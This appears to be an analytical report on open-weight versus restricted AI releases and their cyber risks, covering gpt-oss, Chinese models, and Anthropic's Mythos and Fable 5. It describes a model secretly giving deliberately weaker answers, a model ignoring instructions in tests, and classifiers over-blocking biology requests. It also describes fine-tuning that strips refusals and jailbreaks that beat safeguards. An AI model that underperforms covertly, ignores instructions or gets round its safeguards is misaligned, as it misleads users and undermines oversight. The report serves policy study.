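Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own computers, so a hospital could use one on patient records without sending the records to anyone. Users can also train the model further on their own material (fine-tuning) or study how it works inside. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a business that depends on a downloaded model also knows the developer cannot change or withdraw it.

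A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, repair a weak safeguard and take the model offline. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can do none of this to the copies, including those held by people who want to do harm. The only safeguard that remains in the copies is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this easily. They can also weaken it by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training and standard tests often missed the change.

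A licence is a poor substitute for these controls. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

### Open weights without open information

People can run a model's weights but cannot read them as they would a program's code. Open source software traditionally comes with everything outsiders need to inspect and rebuild it. Özcan and colleagues point out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check what it learned from.

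A developer can also publish a model's weights and say little about its risks. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it published no assessment of the models against its own safety framework. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open model at the time. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had reported no results on the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. A cautious developer would publish this risk information and withhold the potentially dangerous knowledge.

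Open weights let outsiders produce some of the missing information. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it needed no help from Z.ai and could publish whatever it found. Testers of a closed model depend on the developer for access. But a test only shows how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of. A developer could have trained the model to behave differently in some rare situation, and outsiders would have trouble discovering this without the training data.

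### The dispute over marginal risk

In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They worried about extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on essential services. They also argued that developers could achieve many of the aims of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers supervised access or letting outsiders audit a model.

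The next year, researchers led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford objected that most warnings about open models did not establish how much risk the models added. A study might show that a model can write a fraudulent email, for example, without measuring how much easier it makes fraud for someone who already has a search engine. They proposed starting with a specific threat, then asking how serious it is without open models, how well existing defences work against it, how much an open model adds to it and how easily people could defend against the added risk. Most of the studies they examined did not cover all of these points. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images made without consent, but low for the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools.

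The two groups disagree less than it first appears, since Seger and colleagues were mainly writing about future models and Kapoor and colleagues about the existing evidence. Their dispute is over what to do while the evidence is poor. If a developer publishes unless somebody has shown a marginal risk, the proof may arrive after millions of people have downloaded the model. Waiting for somebody to show that publication is safe could mean never publishing, because nobody can rule out every misuse. In the meantime, researchers and small companies have to work without the weights, even though the harm this is meant to prevent is uncertain.

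By 2026 each position had become a policy proposal. Supporters of openness by default put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model. They can cite the uses that only a download allows and the danger of leaving the strongest models to a few companies. Özcan and colleagues would instead release models in tiers, with more openness for models that their developers have shown to be safe, and would have government institutes help set the thresholds. They acknowledge that the tiers protect the public only if nearly every capable developer accepts them, since one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

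Evidence could help settle parts of this dispute. Supporters of openness should become more cautious if experiments show that beginners with an open model can do serious harm that they could not do with a search engine and a safeguarded chatbot, or if investigators trace attacks to open models and find that the attackers had no good substitute. Supporters of restriction should worry less if someone invents a safeguard that survives determined retraining, or if defenders with open models fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Both sides need to know how well closed models' safeguards work, because publishing weights adds little risk if attackers can already talk a closed model into helping.

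*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares Z.ai's next model with safeguarded versions of Claude. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and someone might still find techniques that get past Claude's safeguards. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the open model gives unskilled attackers help they could not easily get from a well-guarded closed one.

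### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often an open model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. The OpenAI team therefore took the attacker's role, assuming an opponent with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

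The team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less able. It then trained one version, with web access, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking. It compared both versions with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

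In biology the retrained model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except one, where it led by a single point. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. No model in the comparison, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints from the testers.

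OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights but not the retrained versions or the detailed method. This gave outsiders much of the risk information without releasing a more dangerous model, but they had to trust the safety group's judgement.

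In the study, OpenAI did not retrain the rival models in the same way as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. But it also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

A more serious objection is that the standard moves whenever another company publishes a better model. On a scale where 60 marks a serious danger, the best open model might score 40. If each new release scores only three points more than the last, the seventh reaches 61, and every developer can truthfully say that its model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and advise developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk.

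Shevlane and Dafoe's rule against counting what rivals are about to publish solves only part of the problem. When a developer judges how much risk its own release would add, it can still reasonably count models that others have already published. Even developers who follow the rule can therefore use one another's releases to justify releasing more capable models.

### What government tests of Chinese models found

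Models with downloadable weights have improved quickly since OpenAI's study. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI's results show why a business might choose a Chinese model even though American ones are stronger.

| Success rate in CAISI's tests (%) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
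|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

The Chinese models are level with Opus 4.8 on the science questions but fall well behind on the harder programming and hacking tasks, which matter less to a company that wants to answer customers' questions.

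GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attack code without stating one. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the model only through prompts, so these results are a lower limit on what someone could do after removing the safeguards.

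In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before it published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The network had no active defenders and a deliberate entry point, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations. In another test, on 41 flaws, K3 never produced an attack that would let an intruder run any code they liked, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20.

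CAISI's findings deserve checking because it works for a government that regards China as a rival, but they agree fairly well with those of other testers. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only an older Claude model on long ones. AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, placed it within the same range.

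In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap between closed and open models had broadly held. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, the model matched a closed model from June. A steady gap reassures people who care about closed models keeping their lead, but it is less comforting to anyone defending a hospital, because the tools available to every attacker keep improving.

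The gap gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models before attackers have similar ones. The short end of AISI's range, four months, is about as long as Project Zero's 90-day deadline plus its 30-day wait after a patch. That gives defenders time for about one round of repairs, provided they find the flaws on the first day.

### Two weeks' delay for GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a small staged release with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. It first gave access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would publish the model about two weeks later, after security checks, and reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity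 Gains*. It could still verify users of its own service, but not people who downloaded the model.

Two weeks is less than a sixth of the time Project Zero allows for fixing a single flaw. Z.ai's partners could have repaired some of their own software in that time, but they could hardly have prepared everyone else. The delay was still better than publishing at once, and this time Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking tests.

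CAISI later called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking so far. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. It also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws was reasonable in 2024, but these results make it unreliable now.

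### Misuse and defence so far

The most serious reported case of misuse comes from South Korea. In late September and early October 2026, an intruder broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports cited by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that open models can be used in serious attacks. To estimate the marginal risk, investigators would also need to know whether the attacker could have done as well with another tool or by getting past a closed model's safeguards.

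Open models have helped defenders too. In July 2026 closed OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and with the help of open models. A defender with its own copy of a model can also keep working if a supplier cuts off its account or the supplier's safeguards mistake the defence for an attack.

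In October so many critical software flaws came to light that people began to speak of a "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsidered his earlier views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). His best guess was that more people and money were going into patching the internet, and reports of overworked emergency teams seemed to him "like the system working". He also cautioned against treating cryptocurrency thefts as a sign of new harm, because that industry has a long history of them. The number of newly disclosed flaws cannot show whether open models have increased cyber risk, since it rises when defenders search harder and does not reveal which models anyone used.

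Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but weak, because companies have records of what people ask their closed models and no such records for models people run at home. Open models therefore probably do both more harm and more good than the public record shows.

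### Why companies give models away

Training a leading model is expensive, so a company that gives one away usually expects to earn money elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes one common motive as commoditising AI, or making it so cheap and widely available that rivals can't charge much for it. A free model can also attract outside programmers and increase demand for the company's other products. Alibaba, for instance, publishes the Qwen models and rents out computers that customers can run them on. Some developers also say that public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing does.

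Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for a company like OpenAI, because Meta's business was not selling access to models. Meta earns its money from advertising and did not want to depend on a competitor's technology. A free model that others helped to improve supported the advertising business and reduced that dependence.

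In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns. Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations that spring, and Meta was spending heavily to recruit researchers so it could catch up. A company in that position has less to gain from publishing a breakthrough that rivals could copy. As with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, Meta's change of position alone does not show whether safety or commercial motives mattered more. However, Meta had published Llama 4 without a safety assessment, which makes the commercial explanation somewhat more likely.

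Few foreign customers would have paid a little-known Chinese firm for a model weaker than the best American ones, or sent it their data. Chinese developers avoided both problems by letting people download their models for free. The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also sees a national strategy in these releases. It reports that China's State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses.

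The committees also report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect the answers of American models and copy their abilities. This limits what a company can achieve by withholding weights, since a rival can copy part of a model's ability from customers' questions and the model's answers. American companies may pay to develop an ability and keep the weights secret for safety or profit, yet a similar model may be available for free some months later.

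### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House committees' report, published on November 20, 2026, names three American companies that use Chinese open models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says they use the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. None of the three immediately answered Smalley's request for comment.

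Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

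The committees attribute this to price, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best American models. In AISI's tests, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. Even a much smaller saving would be noticeable to a company that handles hundreds of thousands of calls a day.

The report compares the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American phone networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. Models are harder to trace, since anyone can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could replace most of the others more easily. The committees also warn that the low price may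 not last, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The chairmen's remedies include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and setting up an American programme to develop open models. The chairmen are Republicans with a record of hostility to the Chinese government, and part of their evidence is classified. Global Times, which is run by the Chinese state, has its own interests. Months earlier, its article *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The accounts from Airbnb and DoorDash are more useful than either side's rhetoric because they explain how the companies limited their dependence on the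 developers.

### Trust, price or control

Airbnb's use of Qwen requires less trust in Alibaba than the number of conversations suggests. Airbnb runs the models on American servers, so it does not have to rely on Alibaba's promises about customer data. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. Airbnb also does not have to trust Alibaba to keep the service running, because it has already downloaded the weights.

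Airbnb still relies on Alibaba for Qwen's training. It can test how Qwen answers guests, but it cannot see everything the model learned or be sure that no unusual request would make it misbehave. The committees' concern that ordinary evaluations may miss such problems applies to any model whose developer keeps the training data secret, including American ones. A company might accept this risk for customer support but not for payments, which would be the limited kind of trust that O'Neill recommends.

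The guests and hosts are in a weaker position than Airbnb because most have probably never heard of Qwen, and they cannot inspect the servers or compare suppliers. Their use of the assistant is no evidence of whether they trust Alibaba, and little evidence of whether they trust Airbnb's choice of model.

Price and control therefore explain most of what the committees found, and the adoption figures are poor evidence of trust in Chinese developers. A better test would be whether businesses switched if an American company offered an equally good open model at the same running cost. If most did, they had been choosing Chinese models for the price. Another test would be how many businesses pay to use Chinese models on the developers' own servers, which means sending the developers their data and trusting what they say happens to it.

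## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and described its abilities and risks in a long system card, but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. Using Mythos required Anthropic's permission, whereas Airbnb can keep running its downloaded copy of Qwen whatever Alibaba decides. Anthropic could point to thousands of flaws that its model had already found, while OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because of misuse that was still hypothetical.

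### Who got access and what they paid

The 11 launch partners were the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They paid $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits towards these charges and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

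On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic discussed the expansion with the US government and the security industry but ran the programme itself. Microsoft's protein researchers, by contrast, had handed decisions about access to a separate organisation, IBBIS.

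### Thousands of flaws and too few people to fix them

Anthropic told the public roughly how many flaws the model had found but described only a few, mostly ones that maintainers had already patched. In its technical account, Anthropic reported that the oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For the rest, the company follows a version of coordinated disclosure. It publishes a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

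Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 400 of these, along with 1,600 lesser bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

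It gave better figures for open-source software, because it had searched more than 1,000 projects itself.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious by those people | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. About one in ten of the checked reports was false, and others described real but less serious flaws. If the unchecked reports are equally reliable, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them.

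Anthropic explained that many reports were still well within the 90-day limit and that it had probably missed some unannounced patches. It also admitted that it was adding to the work of an overloaded profession. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers who were already sorting through worthless AI-generated reports, asked it to slow down. Companies had much more success patching their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. The main obstacle was therefore a shortage of people to check and repair code.

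Anthropic also knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. It meant to report them as soon as it could, but until then its position was similar to that of a government with a stockpile of undisclosed flaws. At the 12.7% rate of rediscovery that Herr and colleagues found, other people would find about 105 of the 827 within a year. That rate predates AI models that search for flaws, so the current rate is probably higher.

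### How long the head start lasted

The argument for restricting Mythos was that defenders needed time. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. But on June 26, only 80 days after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) adds that Sol needed only about a third as much output. The comparison favors OpenAI and covers a single test, but it suggests that Anthropic's lead was short.

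Sol went on general sale on July 9, three days after the 90-day deadline would have passed for a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day it launched Glasswing. Sol had safeguards against misuse, so attackers could not freely use all of its abilities. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the UK's AI Security Institute found comparable to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Defenders had about three months before the public could use a comparable model with safeguards, and about seven before anyone could download such a model.

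Three months was enough for Mozilla, which can send a patch to Firefox users over the internet, but not for a hospital whose equipment depends on code that a volunteer has no time to repair. This difference comes mostly from how hard it is to spread a solution, a question Shevlane and Dafoe raise. The restriction also did not affect attackers who used other models, such as the intruder who broke into South Korean banks that autumn with a tool running on DeepSeek.

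The head start was still useful because partners could fix flaws that would otherwise have remained when K3.1 Pro came out. It would have been more useful if Anthropic had recruited and paid more people to write patches before it began searching for flaws on this scale.

### Whether weaker models could find the same flaws

Some security researchers argued that Anthropic was withholding an ability that people already had. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the security company AISLE, reports that all eight of the other models it tested detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, one of Anthropic's most publicised discoveries, when given the vulnerable code. One was a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. AISLE has its own system for finding and fixing flaws, so it had a commercial reason to play down Mythos.

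*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that AISLE had helped the models a great deal by telling them which parts of the code to examine and hinting at what kind of flaw to look for. Finding a flaw in a whole program is much harder. In a program with 10,000 functions (small units of code), one of which contains a serious flaw, a model that always recognises the flaw but also wrongly flags 5% of sound functions would get a perfect score if tested only on the flawed function, but would raise about 500 false alarms if it checked them all.

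Even with help, the other models were inconsistent. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b worked out how to exploit the old OpenBSD bug in a single run, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe. In tests by another firm, Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the bug in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

In August a researcher reported replicating Mythos's discoveries with ordinary commercial models. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) attributes the result to the workflow that directs the models, which divides up the search and manages its steps. This is stronger evidence than AISLE's, but Anthropic had by then published accounts of the flaws, which made them easier to find again than to discover. CAISI's results also support the sceptics to some extent, since GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored slightly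 higher than Mythos Preview on difficult hacking puzzles.

Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos had an advantage in large searches, although the company may have searched harder the second time. The sceptics were right that finding any single flaw did not require Mythos. If weaker models could find many of the same flaws, the restriction protected people less than Anthropic implied, and maintainers had even more reason to patch quickly.

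### The charge of publicity

Critics who remembered GPT-2 suspected that Anthropic was using the danger to advertise its model. The restriction did attract attention, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, filing confidentially for a public offering about a week before it released a version of Mythos to the public in June.

Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales of its best model, which looks like evidence of sincerity, though the sacrifice may have been smaller than it seems. The company was short of computing capacity, and if it could not have served every customer anyway, it lost less by limiting access to 50. When it released a public version, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, until it had more capacity.

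Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but outside evidence shows that the danger it described was real. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, and Mozilla's tests led to real patches. Anthropic had let other organisations confirm the ability it was warning about. Most researchers outside the programme could not check for themselves, and this continued with Mythos 5, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out.

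### Partners and the firms left out

Access to Mythos gave partners an advantage over their competitors as well as over attackers. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use the model to improve the security products they sell, while firms outside the programme had to use weaker models.

The partners' customers also benefited. Everyone who installed one Palo Alto Networks release got more than five times as many patches as usual. The best argument for choosing large software suppliers first is that one fix at Microsoft or Apple protects far more people than one fix at a small company.

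Some of the benefits went only to partners. At one partner bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account. Banks outside the programme could not use the model to protect their customers. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. After the June expansion, the programme had about 200 partners, at most about 0.1% of that number.

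Those outside the programme could use Anthropic's weaker public models, and qualifying security teams could ask for the tools that partners had built around Mythos. The price of Mythos-level work also fell quickly, and from June 9 those with access to Mythos 5 could do the job that had cost $375 in April for $150. These changes reduced the partners' advantage. Anthropic's figures count what partners found, so they cannot show whether excluded firms lost customers or suffered more break-ins. That would require comparing partners with similar companies outside the programme.

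Anthropic searched small projects' code on the maintainers' behalf, but many maintainers already had more bug reports than they could handle. Access to Mythos would have helped some of them write patches, but they also needed paid time. If Anthropic had divided its $4 million donation equally among 1,000 projects, each would have received $4,000, enough to pay a programmer for only a short time. Anthropic later agreed to support an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process reports.

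Organisations outside the United States were in the weakest position. Most of the launch partners were American, and the international expansion had begun only ten days before the US government stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a public release of Mythos-level abilities. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". The company had worked on the safeguards for months and had doubled the team in the month before launch, so the change was less sudden than it looked. But either the warning was out of date or the release was hurried, and outsiders could not tell what had changed that week.

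Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for Glasswing partners and a few other vetted users. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy Claude by collecting its answers. When a classifier detects one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, without finding one, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

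Anthropic described another safeguard in one paragraph of the 319-page system card but did not mention it in the launch announcement. Fable would give deliberately weaker answers to requests for help with building the most advanced AI models, such as help with the systems used to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, including that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic could alter the user's request, adjust the model's internal activity while it answered, or apply a small amount of extra training. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

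The reaction began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that even safety experts who usually agreed with Anthropic objected. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, called losing access to tools for his work in this way "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House science policy adviser who later joined OpenAI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies. Developers had already complained that year about unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so some had less patience for another hidden change.

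Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On June 11, Anthropic published a revised card with a note that it had changed both the safeguard and its description. Under the new rule, set out in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in the Claude apps goes to the latest Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal by default, with a category indicating the reason, and can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

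### Refusing openly and misleading the user

Anthropic could have defended the policy by pointing out that it had announced it. Thompson's test for government secrets allows officials to hide the details of what they do under a published rule, and this rule was public, though hard to find. But Thompson was writing about governments that say nothing, whereas Fable's users received an answer that they would naturally have taken for the model's best attempt, as Anthropic intended. The policy was therefore deception as well as withholding, and Bok's distinction between lies and secrets counts against it.

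Users who don't know that an answer has been weakened may act on it, whereas a refusal would let them try another model, ask a colleague or report a classifier mistake. For example, a researcher might abandon a good idea because Fable's code for testing it performed badly. Early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, so Anthropic knew that such limits could make answers worse in unpredictable ways.

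Concealment also harms people the policy was not meant to affect. Suppose a laboratory sends Fable 1,000 requests and the classifier flags 50. If the laboratory is notified, it has to redo those 50, but otherwise it has to check all 1,000 or accept that some are unreliable. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% covers the answers it would have weakened, but many more people would have had reason to doubt their answers.

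The risk of evasion does not explain why Anthropic hid only the limit on AI research, because the company already used visible safeguards against hacking and biological weapons, where successful evasion could do more immediate harm. Evasion is still the best argument for hiding the limit, since people can reword a request until a visible refusal stops appearing. Anthropic also warned that making the safeguard visible might mean blocking more innocent requests while it refined the classifiers.

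Deception is easier to defend when there is strong evidence against a particular person. For example, a bank might keep a suspected fraudster talking while it traces the call. But Fable's classifiers judged requests mainly by their subject, so they would have caught honest researchers along with anyone who meant harm.

Visible limits also let outsiders measure a model properly. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index in place of Fable. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores to account for these replacements. If Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable's answers instead, testers might have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability at certain tasks.

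### Why a limit on rivals looks self-interested

The argument over the limit's purpose continued after the limit was made visible. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the classifiers enforced that rule against those most willing to break it.

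The same rule protects Anthropic's business. Withholding help with building AI slows down a developer's competitors, whereas withholding help with biological weapons loses it a few customers it would not want anyway. The rule is therefore weak evidence of concern for safety, as is OpenAI's silence about GPT-4.

Jeremy Howard, who had also commented on GPT-2, objected more specifically that Anthropic could still use the full model for its own research, so the most advanced AI would keep improving while the company's lead grew. Anthropic had said it was also concerned about the overall pace of AI development, and a limit that exempted its own researchers only partly addressed that concern. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than its rivals', but the rivals could say the same about theirs.

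Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that concentrating these abilities would slow research on diseases such as cancer. The classifier was supposed to affect only work on the most advanced language models, so most medical researchers should not have noticed it. However, Fable's separate biology safeguard was so broad at launch that it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, which strengthened Neyshabur's complaint.

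In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the limit but not the concealment, arguing that Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help others build advanced models even if its motive was partly competitive. This seems right, since few people expect a company to help its rivals. But if Anthropic did have a competitive motive, it would have been more credible if it had stated that motive alongside safety. People who suspect a company of disguising commercial decisions as safety measures may dismiss its next warning, even one as well supported as the warning about Mythos.

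### What the US government required in June

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that set up voluntary testing of advanced models and ruled out any mandatory licence or clearance before release. Ten days later, the government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

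Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

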